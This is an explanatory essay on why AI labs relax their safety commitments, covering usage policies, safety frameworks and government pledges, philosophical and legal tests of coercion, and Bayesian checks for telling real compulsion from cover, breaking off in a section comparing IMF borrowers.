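# Coercion or cover: judging why AI labs relax their safety commitments

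## What have AI labs promised, and how can a promise be relaxed?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its research division DeepMind), Meta and xAI. When their products first reached a mass audience in 2022 and 2023, few laws dealt specifically with what they could build or sell, and many of the limits on them came from their own safety commitments. A safety commitment is a lab's public statement that it will or will not do something in order to limit harm from its AI.

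Since 2024 several labs have loosened or withdrawn their commitments. OpenAI removed a ban on military use, Google rewrote its ethical principles, and Anthropic gave up a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were not ready. Labs have often explained such changes by pointing to governments, rivals or geopolitics. If outside pressure really forced a change, much of the blame belongs to whoever applied it, but if the lab wanted the change anyway, the pressure was an excuse. To judge which it was, an outsider has to start with what the lab promised.

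### Four kinds of commitment

A usage policy sets out what a lab's customers may do with its models. Until January 2024, for example, OpenAI's list of forbidden uses included "military and warfare". The rules formally bind customers, but publishing them also works as a promise to everyone else about what the lab will refuse to sell. However, the lab enforces the rules itself and can agree to different terms in a contract with a particular customer.

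Statements of principle are broader and concern the lab's own conduct. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons.

Safety frameworks, the policies labs publish for managing catastrophic risk, are longer and more technical. They name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

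Labs have also made pledges to governments, which a lab cannot edit on its own afterwards. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it) and to let outsiders report security flaws. Finally, they agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple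 signed in July 2024.

These promises came with no penalty for breaking them and no system for checking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to check them afterwards, using 30 yes-or-no indicators to cover the eight commitments and looking for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public proof, and companies have reasonable security grounds for not describing their defences. Still, the public could not tell whether most signatories had kept that promise.

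Sixteen companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They could change their approaches, but agreed to explain publicly what had changed and why. Because signatories have already agreed to explain revisions, the fact that a company gives a reason is weak evidence about its motive.

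On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

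### How a safety framework works

In a framework, a lab promises safeguards against abilities its models do not have yet, so the promise is usually conditional. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its original RSP, calls this an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability, then the lab must have a set of safeguards in place.

A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards are called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also restricts who can be exempt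 from this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and maintains security controls against theft of the model's weights. It activated these safeguards in May 2025.

The lab tests a model during development and compares the results with the threshold. If the model falls well short, work continues. If the model has reached the threshold, or the lab cannot rule that out, the safeguards must be ready. If they are not, the lab stops training or delays the release until they are. This is the pause commitment, which the original RSP included. Without it, a lab could admit that it lacks the safeguards and continue anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in terms of risk management. The lab pairs a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of control, and pauses if it cannot achieve the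 control.

The scheme depends on someone being able to tell when a model has crossed the line, which has turned out to be hard. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. When it was unsure, Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

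Labs also word some commitments so loosely that there is little to take back later. Stelling and her co-authors, all at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for steps as large as pausing development.

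### Six ways to relax a promise

A lab can rewrite its own usage policy, principles or framework without asking anyone outside the company. Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

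Imagine a lab called Halden, whose framework contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until outside testers have spent thirty days trying, and failing, to break its safeguards."

Halden can repeal the sentence by deleting it. This is the most embarrassing option and probably the most honest, because anyone who kept the old version will notice the deletion.

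A lab can relax a promise by narrowing its wording. If "a dangerous pathogen" becomes "a pathogen on the government's restricted list", the promise reads much as it did before, but it no longer covers a newly engineered virus. Anthropic made this kind of edit in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. A new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic (2026) lists the edit as a minor revision in its public log, and the company argued that so few employees could steal a model that the exclusion did not significantly change the risk.

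Adding a condition is a subtler way to relax a promise. Suppose Halden writes that the thirty days apply "unless a competitor has released a comparable model without such testing". The edit has no immediate effect, but it lets Halden skip the test later if a rival releases such a model. A provision like this is a competitor clause. Anthropic's first RSP had a very narrow one, for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless bad actor. Williams and Freund recount that the second version widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

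Halden might instead move the thirty-day test from its framework to a non-binding "roadmap" of things it hopes to achieve. The testing may continue exactly as before, but if it stops, Halden will have missed a goal without breaking a promise. Anthropic did something similar in its 2026 rewrite with its commitment to protect model weights from theft by hostile states. It now recommends that standard to the whole industry and no longer promises to meet it alone.

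A lab can relax a promise by changing the threshold that triggers a safeguard, without changing the safeguard itself. If Halden's sentence referred to a model that can guide a novice "without any other source of help", the thirty days would remain, but fewer models would trigger them. Under Anthropic's first RSP, a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggers further testing instead. It explained that the ability, at the level it had originally specified, did not warrant the stronger safeguards.

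Halden can also break the promise without changing its wording, by releasing the model after twelve days. Outsiders won't know about such a breach unless the lab or someone inside it discloses it. Also in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses of its own, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of its policy, released at the same time, extended the interval to six months.

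The main way to relax a pledge to governments is to not comply with it, since no signatory can edit the text alone. A lab that deletes the pause commitment from its own framework is still a signatory to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model or system in the extreme case. The lab can argue that the Seoul text allows its approach to evolve, but how much change the text allows is debatable.

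Many edits don't relax a commitment. Some thresholds were badly drawn, and a lab should be able to act on what it learns about its models. Stelling and her co-authors found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they point out that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a lab publishes no change log. One revision can also weaken some commitments and strengthen others. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably.

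A lab can also do more than its written commitments require. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was voluntary and applied to releases. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down but still called a halt to AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

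### The main cases

Most of the argument about whether labs were pushed to relax their commitments concerns four episodes. The last involves a contract term called "any lawful use", which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits, even if the lab's own policy forbids it.

| Date | What happened | Reason the lab stated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy | To make the rules clearer and easier to apply |
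| February 2025 | Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons | Global competition for AI leadership, in which democracies should lead |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its RSP | Pausing alone could leave the lead to less careful developers |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use"; Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Such uses can undermine democratic values or exceed what current AI can do reliably |

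OpenAI presented its 2024 edit as a clarification and did not claim to have been compelled. Google wrote about competition and geopolitics but named nobody who had threatened it. Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment mostly by pointing to rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, where one developer pauses and others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Only the Pentagon openly threatened a lab, and that lab, Anthropic, held to its limits.

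In the first three cases, anyone could compare the old text with the new one and read the accompanying explanation, but nobody outside the lab could see the motive. A lab that gave way under duress and a lab that had been waiting for an excuse might publish the same edit, and quite possibly the same explanation, because the rivals and the geopolitical tension exist whether or not they influenced the decision. An outside pressure is cover when a lab cites it to excuse a change it would have made anyway, so even a true statement about competitors can serve as cover.

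## When does pressure on a lab amount to coercion?

Labs and their critics use "forced" to describe everything from a court order to a shift in political opinion in Washington. Philosophers and judges have narrower tests for coercion, which they developed for cases involving robbers, employers and traders. These tests also work for AI labs, and much of the pressure labs have cited does not meet them.

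### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern discussion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Suppose a government wants a lab to stop enforcing its ban on military use. On Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies it, the government coerces the lab if and only if six things are true:

1. The government aims to keep the lab from enforcing the ban.
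2. It communicates a claim to the lab.
3. According to the claim, the government will respond to enforcement with some consequence that makes enforcing the ban less attractive than giving it up.
4. The lab finds the claim credible.
5. The lab stops enforcing the ban.
6. Part of its reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A threat that fails is therefore only attempted coercion. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, so the Pentagon did not coerce it in Nozick's sense, however serious the threats were. Some philosophers instead define coercion by what the coercer does, whether or not it works. But when a lab has given way, an outsider needs to know whether anyone made a threat and whether the lab acted because of it, and Nozick's conditions cover both.

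The conditions so far don't separate threats from offers, because both can take the same form. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she hands over her wallet. A travel agent tells a customer that he won't get a holiday unless he pays. We can tell the two apart by comparing the outcome the listener likes less with a baseline, which is how things would normally stand without the proposal. People who keep their wallets normally go unharmed, so being hurt would leave the passer-by worse off than her baseline, and the robber has made a threat. The travel agent has made an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

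"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick gave the example of a slave owner who beats a slave regularly, then one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, which seems absurd, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the target prefers when the two differ. Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, wanted to go by the target's preferences in every case. But that would wrongly imply that a power company coerces customers who never pay when it threatens to cut them off, since they would prefer free electricity.

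Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the standard work, chose the moral baseline and set two conditions. The proposer must threaten to make the target worse off than it ought to be, which usually means violating its rights. The target must also have no reasonable choice but to give in, which depends on what the coercer demands as well as what it threatens. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but few people would say the same about committing murder. Similarly, a threat that excused a lab for delaying a report might not excuse it for removing a safeguard against biological weapons.

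Together, these conditions define coercion as getting a lab to act by threatening to leave it worse off than it is entitled to be, so that it has no reasonable alternative. *Legal and Extra Legal Voluntariness*, which defends a similar two-part test for contracts, stresses that the parts are independent. Pressure isn't wrongful just because it worked, so a lab can't establish coercion only by describing how much the pressure hurt.

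### Declining to buy and blacklisting

Suppose Halden, the imaginary lab, has a usage policy that forbids customers to choose military targets with its model. A defence ministry says it will sign a $200 million contract if Halden drops the rule, and will buy from someone else if it doesn't. Halden would like the contract, but keeping the rule would only leave it where it started, without a contract it never had a right to, so the ministry has made an offer.

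An offer can be worse than the one before it without being a threat. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off, but he hasn't threatened them.

Now suppose the ministry says that if the rule stays, it will bar every company that sells to the government from using Halden's products, even for work unrelated to defence. Halden would lose customers such as banks, hospitals and software firms that had no complaint about it. This is a threat, because it would leave Halden worse off than if the ministry had never called, and worse off than it is entitled to be, since a buyer's right to choose its own supplier doesn't include a right to choose everyone else's. A government could have good grounds for such a ban, for instance if Halden's software contained a back door for a foreign state. But then it would not drop the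 ban as soon as Halden gave up an unrelated rule about targeting.

Whether this threat amounts to coercion depends on Halden's alternatives. Halden can refuse if the companies concerned bring in 3% of its revenue, but it probably can't if they bring in 60% and no court will rule before the money runs out.

### Economic duress

The harder cases fall between these two, such as when a customer threatens to end a contract that a firm already depends on. Judges decide such cases under the doctrine of economic duress, which lets a party cancel a contract if the other side obtained it through improper economic pressure. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, set out the usual American test. The victim must show that the other party made a threat or took some action, that the threat or action was improper, and that it left the victim no reasonable alternative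 to agreeing.

Hard circumstances alone don't amount to coercion. In 2018 a US court upheld the sale of a painting whose owners had sold it to secure their own safety, because the buyer had not caused their plight. The size of the loss doesn't determine whether a threat is coercive either. Kiener and Patterson borrow two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a customer demands entry to a struggling club's VIP area and threatens either to stop coming or to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, but only the threat to spread rumours invalidates the owner's consent. Similarly, a lab could lose the same revenue to a departing customer as to an unlawful blacklist, but the blacklist would be the greater wrong.

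The leading English case is *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), decided by the UK Supreme Court. Times Travel was a small agency that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, all operated by one airline. In 2012, during a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, both of which their contract allowed. To stay in business, the agency signed a new contract that waived its claims, the largest of which came to about £1.2 million. Nobody disputed that the airline's threats caused the agency to sign, or that it had no reasonable alternative, but the agency lost because the court did not consider the pressure illegitimate.

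The English judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can occasionally count as duress, but they disagreed about when. Lord Hodge, with the majority, limited it to narrow situations, such as exploiting knowledge of someone's crime. Lord Burrows asked whether the threatening party had deliberately made its victim vulnerable and then made a demand in bad faith. In an American case from 1954, a company threatened to have a man prosecuted over an unrelated matter unless he paid a debt, and the court called this duress even if he owed the money. An official who offered to drop a legitimate investigation of a lab in return for a change in its usage policy would be doing something similar. These rules would give little support to a lab whose only complaint was that a large customer had left.

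American courts also count the chance to sue as a reasonable alternative, even when suing is difficult or costly. A lab with a strong case and enough cash to wait for a ruling would therefore struggle to show duress.

Kiener and Patterson think the courts give too much weight to whether the pressured party had a reasonable alternative. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a part to fulfil a government contract, and a supplier that suddenly demands five times the usual price. Paying and refusing would do about equal damage, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, yet the supplier is plainly exploiting the manufacturer. They would ask instead whether the party applying the pressure behaved so badly that it lost the standing to enforce the deal.

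That question is useful for judging the supplier, or a government that wants to hold a lab to a contract, but less useful for judging the lab. Most of the people who relied on a safety commitment were not parties to the deal, and they care about whether the lab could reasonably have kept its word. A test for judging the lab should therefore still require that it had no reasonable alternative.

### Ranking the pressures on labs

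The pressures that labs most often face run roughly from strongest to weakest as follows.

| Pressure | Does anyone threaten the lab? | Does the lab have a right not to suffer the loss? | Can it reasonably refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Yes, with penalties | Only if the order is unlawful or unjust | Rarely, except by going to court |
| Threat of punishment | Yes | Usually, if the punishment is unlawful or has nothing to do with the demand | Depends on the size of the loss and the speed of the courts |
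| Loss of a contract | Sometimes | Rarely, unless the customer breaks the contract | Usually, if it has other customers |
| Competition from rivals | No | No | Usually, at a cost in revenue or influence |
| Investor demands | Sometimes | Rarely, since investors may withhold new money | Depends on who controls the board and how soon the lab needs cash |
| Changed political mood | Not directly | No | Usually |

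The order is a rule of thumb. A lab with two months' cash left will fear its investors more than its rivals.

Wertheimer's definition has an odd implication for legal orders. If a law is just, punishing a lab for breaking it doesn't leave the lab worse off than it ought to be, so the law doesn't coerce the lab. The legal philosopher William Edmundson accepts that conclusion. Others find it perverse to say that police and prisons don't coerce, and speak of justified coercion instead. This disagreement matters little when judging a lab. Either way, a valid order that the lab can't lawfully refuse explains the change in its commitments, and the debate shifts to whether the government should have issued the order.

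A political mood is usually too vague to be a threat, because nobody has told the lab what will happen if it keeps its policy. John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion", but most later philosophers don't count mere disapproval as coercion. The exception is when a government has already punished someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a powerful agent whose past conduct is well known may get its way without many overt threats. If a ministry has blacklisted one lab for refusing a demand, another lab may have grounds to fear the same punishment without being explicitly threatened. An outsider would still want to know that the ministry had at least hinted at the same demand.

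### Can competition coerce?

Labs most naturally cite competition from rivals as the pressure on them, and the argument that it coerces them starts from a collective action problem. Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both keep a costly safeguard and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that lab earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each lab therefore earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival drops it. So both drop it and earn 2. Both would have preferred to keep it and earn 3, but neither could have secured that result alone.

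The philosopher Serena Olsaretti gives this argument its best theoretical support. In her view, a choice is involuntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, whether or not another person created the situation. Market pressure can therefore make a choice involuntary, much as a threat can. On this account, a lab that dropped a safeguard because it would otherwise have gone bankrupt could say that it did not do so voluntarily.

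An older dispute about wages raised the same question. *Coercive Wage Offers*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Zimmerman, quotes C. B. Macpherson's view that a worker with no choice but to sell his labour is coerced. It also quotes Nozick's reply that a choice between bad options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. A rival lab that releases a better model is normally within its rights. It also fails Nozick's earlier test for coercion, because it makes no demand. It will release the model whether or not the first lab keeps its safeguards, and it may even prefer that the first lab keep them.

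Labs also chose to enter the race, and they choose to stay in it. That matters for blame, because people who say they had no choice must usually explain how they got into that position. A father who neglected his children because he was in prison has a real excuse only if he wasn't to blame for being there. The labs help create the competitive pressure too, since each lab's releases add to the pressure on the others.

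A lab that stays in the field because leaving might do no good is still making a choice. If it withdrew, the other labs would carry on, and its founders may have entered in the first place because they expected others to build the technology anyway. These are reasons to think staying was wise, but they don't show that the lab was forced to stay.

Zimmerman's own view suggests that competitors could coerce a lab by cutting off its alternatives. He imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander very low wages and also stops her building a boat to leave. The low wages alone might be exploitation, but preventing her from leaving makes the offer coercive. Rivals that sabotaged a lab's other sources of income would be acting like that employer. A lab that had lobbied against a rule binding all its competitors would have helped close off its own way out of the competitive pressure.

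How much good behaviour hurts a firm in a competitive market is also an empirical question. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2022) modelled when firms can keep up harmful but profitable practices under competition, and found that this depends on the market. For example, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to such practices if the firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Frontier AI has a few large firms, so that result may not carry over. But a lab that blames competition still has to show that keeping its promise would have threatened its survival, not just its growth.

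Competitive pressure is therefore better treated as separate from coercion. Usually nobody has threatened the lab, and it has an alternative it could live with, such as being smaller. The pressure can still be severe, and a law that binds every lab may be a better remedy than blaming one of them.

### Coerced, justified, both or neither

A lab that admits nobody coerced it may still have been right to change its policy. It might have learned that a threshold was badly set, or concluded that being the only lab to keep a promise would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic gave mainly the second kind of reason for dropping its pause commitment. Philosophers call this kind of defense a justification, meaning that the act was permissible in the circumstances, or even required. Someone who offers an excuse instead concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the agent was fully to blame.

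A lab can't justify relaxing a safety commitment merely by pointing to its rivals. *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, a business ethics paper, observes that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral defence of otherwise immoral conduct. The lab also needs a claim about consequences, for example that its restraint would achieve nothing while its presence at the frontier reduces the danger. Outsiders can then dispute that claim on its merits.

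A lab that gives in to real coercion can still do wrong. One common principle is that a person under threat should choose the lesser evil, so she may not kill someone to avoid being injured. The principle has well-known problems, such as implying that someone may take a stranger's spare kidney to save a life, but it helps explain why the harm to third parties matters. A threat to a lab's revenue, however unjust, would not justify releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

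In the Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), Wertheimer discussed an example of Harry Frankfurt's in which police threaten to beat a prisoner, and he confesses and implicates his accomplices. A court may throw out the confession because the police coerced it, but the accomplices may still blame him for talking. Wertheimer concluded that whether the confession was coerced need not have a single answer, because it depends on what the answer is for. Similarly, a lab that signs a contract giving up its limits under threat might have good grounds to escape the contract, while the people who relied on its promise to keep those limits could still fairly say that it should have held out.

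Another reason not to excuse labs too readily is that doing so encourages threats. If the public forgives any company that gives in to a threat, companies lose less by giving in, and threats work more often. A government has less reason to threaten a lab that it expects to refuse.

### Mixed motives

Few decisions have a single cause. A lab may fear a ministry's threat and also want the ministry's money. Nozick required only that avoiding the threatened harm be part of the target's reason for acting, which is easy to satisfy. English law requires more. The Times Travel judgment quotes an earlier ruling that the pressure must be "a significant cause" of the agreement. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Updates to the Law*, the trial judge in that case applied a "but for" test, which asks whether the travel agency would have signed without the pressure.

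The "but for" test suits labs best, because it separates coercion from cover. The test is whether the lab would have kept the commitment without the pressure. Suppose Halden decides in January to drop its targeting rule so that it can bid for defence contracts. In February, before it has announced anything, an official threatens to blacklist it over the rule, and in March Halden deletes the rule and blames the threat. The threat was real and wrongful, and might have been enough to make Halden give way even if it had wanted to keep the rule. But Halden had already decided to drop the rule, so the threat is cover. The official is still to blame for making the threat, and blaming the government doesn't mean blaming Halden any less.

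The test works only when applied to a specific change. For example, Halden may have planned to narrow its rule in the autumn, but the threat made it delete the whole rule in the spring. In that case, the pressure explains why Halden acted sooner and went further than it had planned, but Halden is still responsible for the narrowing.

The test is also much easier to apply to threats than to competition. An outsider can take away a threat by imagining only that one conversation never happened, but taking away competition means imagining a different industry, in which the lab might never have made the commitment.

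## What would outsiders see if the compulsion were real?

To apply the "but for" test, an outsider has to judge what a lab would have done if nobody had pressured it. Nobody can observe that directly, and labs rarely publish minutes of the meetings where they make these decisions. The lab's own explanation is the easiest evidence to find, but it is one of the least useful.

### Why the lab's own account counts for little

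Suppose Halden, the imaginary lab, deletes its rule against choosing military targets and announces that the defence ministry left it no choice. Halden would probably say this if it were true, but it would also have good reason to say it if it had wanted to sell to the military all along, because customers and employees who dislike the change would then blame the ministry. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't verify it. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a driver signals a turn, but a lab wants the public to excuse it whether or not it deserves it.

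A lab that accuses a named official of making a threat on a particular day risks a denial, and perhaps the loss of a customer. Blaming "the competitive environment" carries little risk, since nobody in particular will deny it. A specific accusation is therefore somewhat better evidence than a vague one. But a lab that really was forced may keep quiet to avoid angering the government further, so silence doesn't show that a lab wasn't forced.

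A piece of evidence helps only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The two hypotheses here are that Halden was forced, meaning it would have kept the rule without the pressure, and that it was willing, meaning it would have dropped the rule anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, has a simple form when there are only two hypotheses:

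odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Written out, with F for forced, W for willing and E for the evidence:

P(F given E) / P(W given E) = [P(F) / P(W)] × [P(E given F) / P(E given W)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if Halden was forced divided by its probability if Halden was willing. A ratio above 1 favours "forced", a ratio below 1 favours "willing", and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If a forced lab would blame the ministry 90% of the time and a willing one 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Halden was forced would move only to 53% on hearing Halden blame the ministry.

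"Forced" here covers any pressure, including competition, without which the lab would not have relaxed its commitment. Whether the pressure was also coercion is a separate question, though some of the same evidence helps answer it.

### The seven checks

Seven kinds of public evidence tend to be more useful for telling real compulsion from a cover story. Labs can fake all of them to some extent, but some are much harder to fake than others.

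The source check means looking for a named person or body behind the threat, a dated demand and a stated penalty. The best evidence comes from the party applying the pressure or from a court record, because a lab can't easily invent either. A confirmed threat shows that there was pressure, but not that the pressure changed the lab's decision. A lab can also ask a friendly official for a stern letter, or describe a polite request as an order. Some real threats are never written down, so the lack of a written threat is only modest evidence against a lab.

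A demand can't have forced a decision that the lab had already made. The announcement date is a poor guide to when the lab decided, so outsiders should look for earlier preparations, such as job advertisements for defence salespeople, bids for military contracts, or lobbying for the change. If Halden hired a military sales team in the autumn and received the threat in the spring, the threat probably didn't create its interest in military sales. A lab can also make an unpopular change look forced by delaying it until someone makes a suitable threat.

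The fit check compares what the lab changed with what the pressure required. If the ministry asked only for an exemption for its own analysts and Halden deleted the rule for every customer, the excess would need another explanation, because a lab that valued the rule would normally give up as little of it as possible. The explanation could be innocent. Halden may have wanted to avoid running two policies, or expected other ministries to make the same demand. A lab can try to pass this check dishonestly by encouraging the ministry to demand more, or by making the change in stages so that each one looks modest.

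Resistance is harder to fake because it costs money. A lab that secretly wanted the change would have little reason to pay to fight it, so outsiders should check whether the lab refused at first, went to court, gave up a contract, or offered a narrower concession. They should measure the cost against the lab's means, since a lawsuit that would strain a small company is a minor expense for a large one, and a protest in a press release costs almost nothing. A lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because a lab facing immediate ruin may give in on the first day. But a lab that never asked for better terms can't easily claim that it had no reasonable alternative.

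Outsiders can compare labs that faced the same demand. If one kept its rule without serious harm to itself, the demand alone probably didn't compel the others to drop theirs. If even the most cautious labs gave way, the pressure looks stronger, though labs can all give way for the same bad reason, each citing the others. The comparison works only when the labs were similarly exposed, because a company that earns most of its money from advertising can refuse a defence contract more easily than one that relies on sales to government. Labs can exploit this by choosing which peers to compare themselves with.

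The gain check compares the lab's position after the change with its position before the pressure began, because almost any deal looks good next to a threatened loss. Halden gained nothing if it only kept its existing customers, but winning a $200 million contract would have given it a motive unrelated to the threat. A gain by itself is weak evidence against coercion, since a ministry may threaten and reward a lab at the same time, and a lab forced into a market may still try to make money there. A lab can also hide a gain by delaying it or by selling through a partner.

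The last check is whether the lab reverses the change once the pressure lifts, which can take years. When the official leaves office, a court blocks the threat, or rivals adopt the safeguard, a lab that was forced has a reason to restore its commitment that a willing lab lacks. Restoring a commitment usually means giving up revenue, so it is convincing evidence of coercion. But even a lab that was forced may have built a business on the relaxed rule by then and no longer want the old one back. A lab can also restore a weaker version under the old name. Before the pressure lifts, outsiders can look at whether the lab named a date or a condition for restoring the commitment. Such a promise is easy to make, but anyone can check later whether the lab kept it.

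### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that Halden was forced and then learns three things. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if forced | Chance if willing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: a dated letter in which the ministry threatens to blacklist Halden | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Timing: Halden deleted the rule within two weeks of receiving such a letter | 54% | 12% | 4.5 |
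| Gain: Halden won a large contract from the ministry soon afterwards | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

If we start from even odds, 1 to 1, and multiply by all three factors, we get 1 × 3 × 4.5 × 0.5 = 6.75, or odds of 6.75 to 1 that Halden was forced. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 6.75 / 7.75, or 87%.

This is too high, because it counts the letter twice. Halden can't delete the rule within two weeks of receiving a letter unless it receives one, so most of the 4.5 in the second row is already counted in the first. The outsider should instead ask how likely the quick deletion was once the letter had arrived. In this example, a forced lab that receives a letter deletes the rule within two weeks 90% of the time (54 divided by 60). A willing lab does so 60% of the time (12 divided by 20), because it has a convenient excuse in the letter and no reason to wait. The correct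 ratio for timing is therefore 90 / 60, or 1.5. Assuming that the contract's ratio doesn't depend on the other two findings, the odds are 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 2.25 to 1, and the probability is 69%.

Several of the seven checks overlap like this. A lawsuit is evidence of resistance, but it also tends to make the threatening letter public. A change that is wider than the demand usually brings in more customers, so the checks for fit and gain often give the same result. Five checks that point the same way may therefore be only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

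The starting odds matter too. An outsider who began more suspicious, at 3 to 1 that Halden was willing, would end at 43% on the same evidence. If no letter had surfaced, that would have been evidence that Halden was willing. In this example, a forced lab produces no public letter 40% of the time and a willing one 80% of the time. The ratio is one half, so an outsider who started at 50% would drop to 33%.

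### Governments that wanted the IMF's conditions

Even odds were a convenient assumption. If people hardly ever used outside pressure as cover, it would be fairer to start by believing the lab. The best-studied comparison is governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to countries in financial trouble. In return, a government usually has to cut spending, raise taxes and interest rates, or devalue its currency. The conventional view is that governments accept these conditions only because they need the loan.

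Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, argues that some governments want the IMF's conditions, partly because they can blame the Fund for unpopular policies and partly because the agreement helps a leader defeat opponents at home. A president or finance minister can sign an IMF agreement without the legislature, but the legislature may have to approve the actual reforms. Once the agreement is signed, rejecting the reforms can mean losing the loan and frightening away creditors and investors, so some opponents give way.

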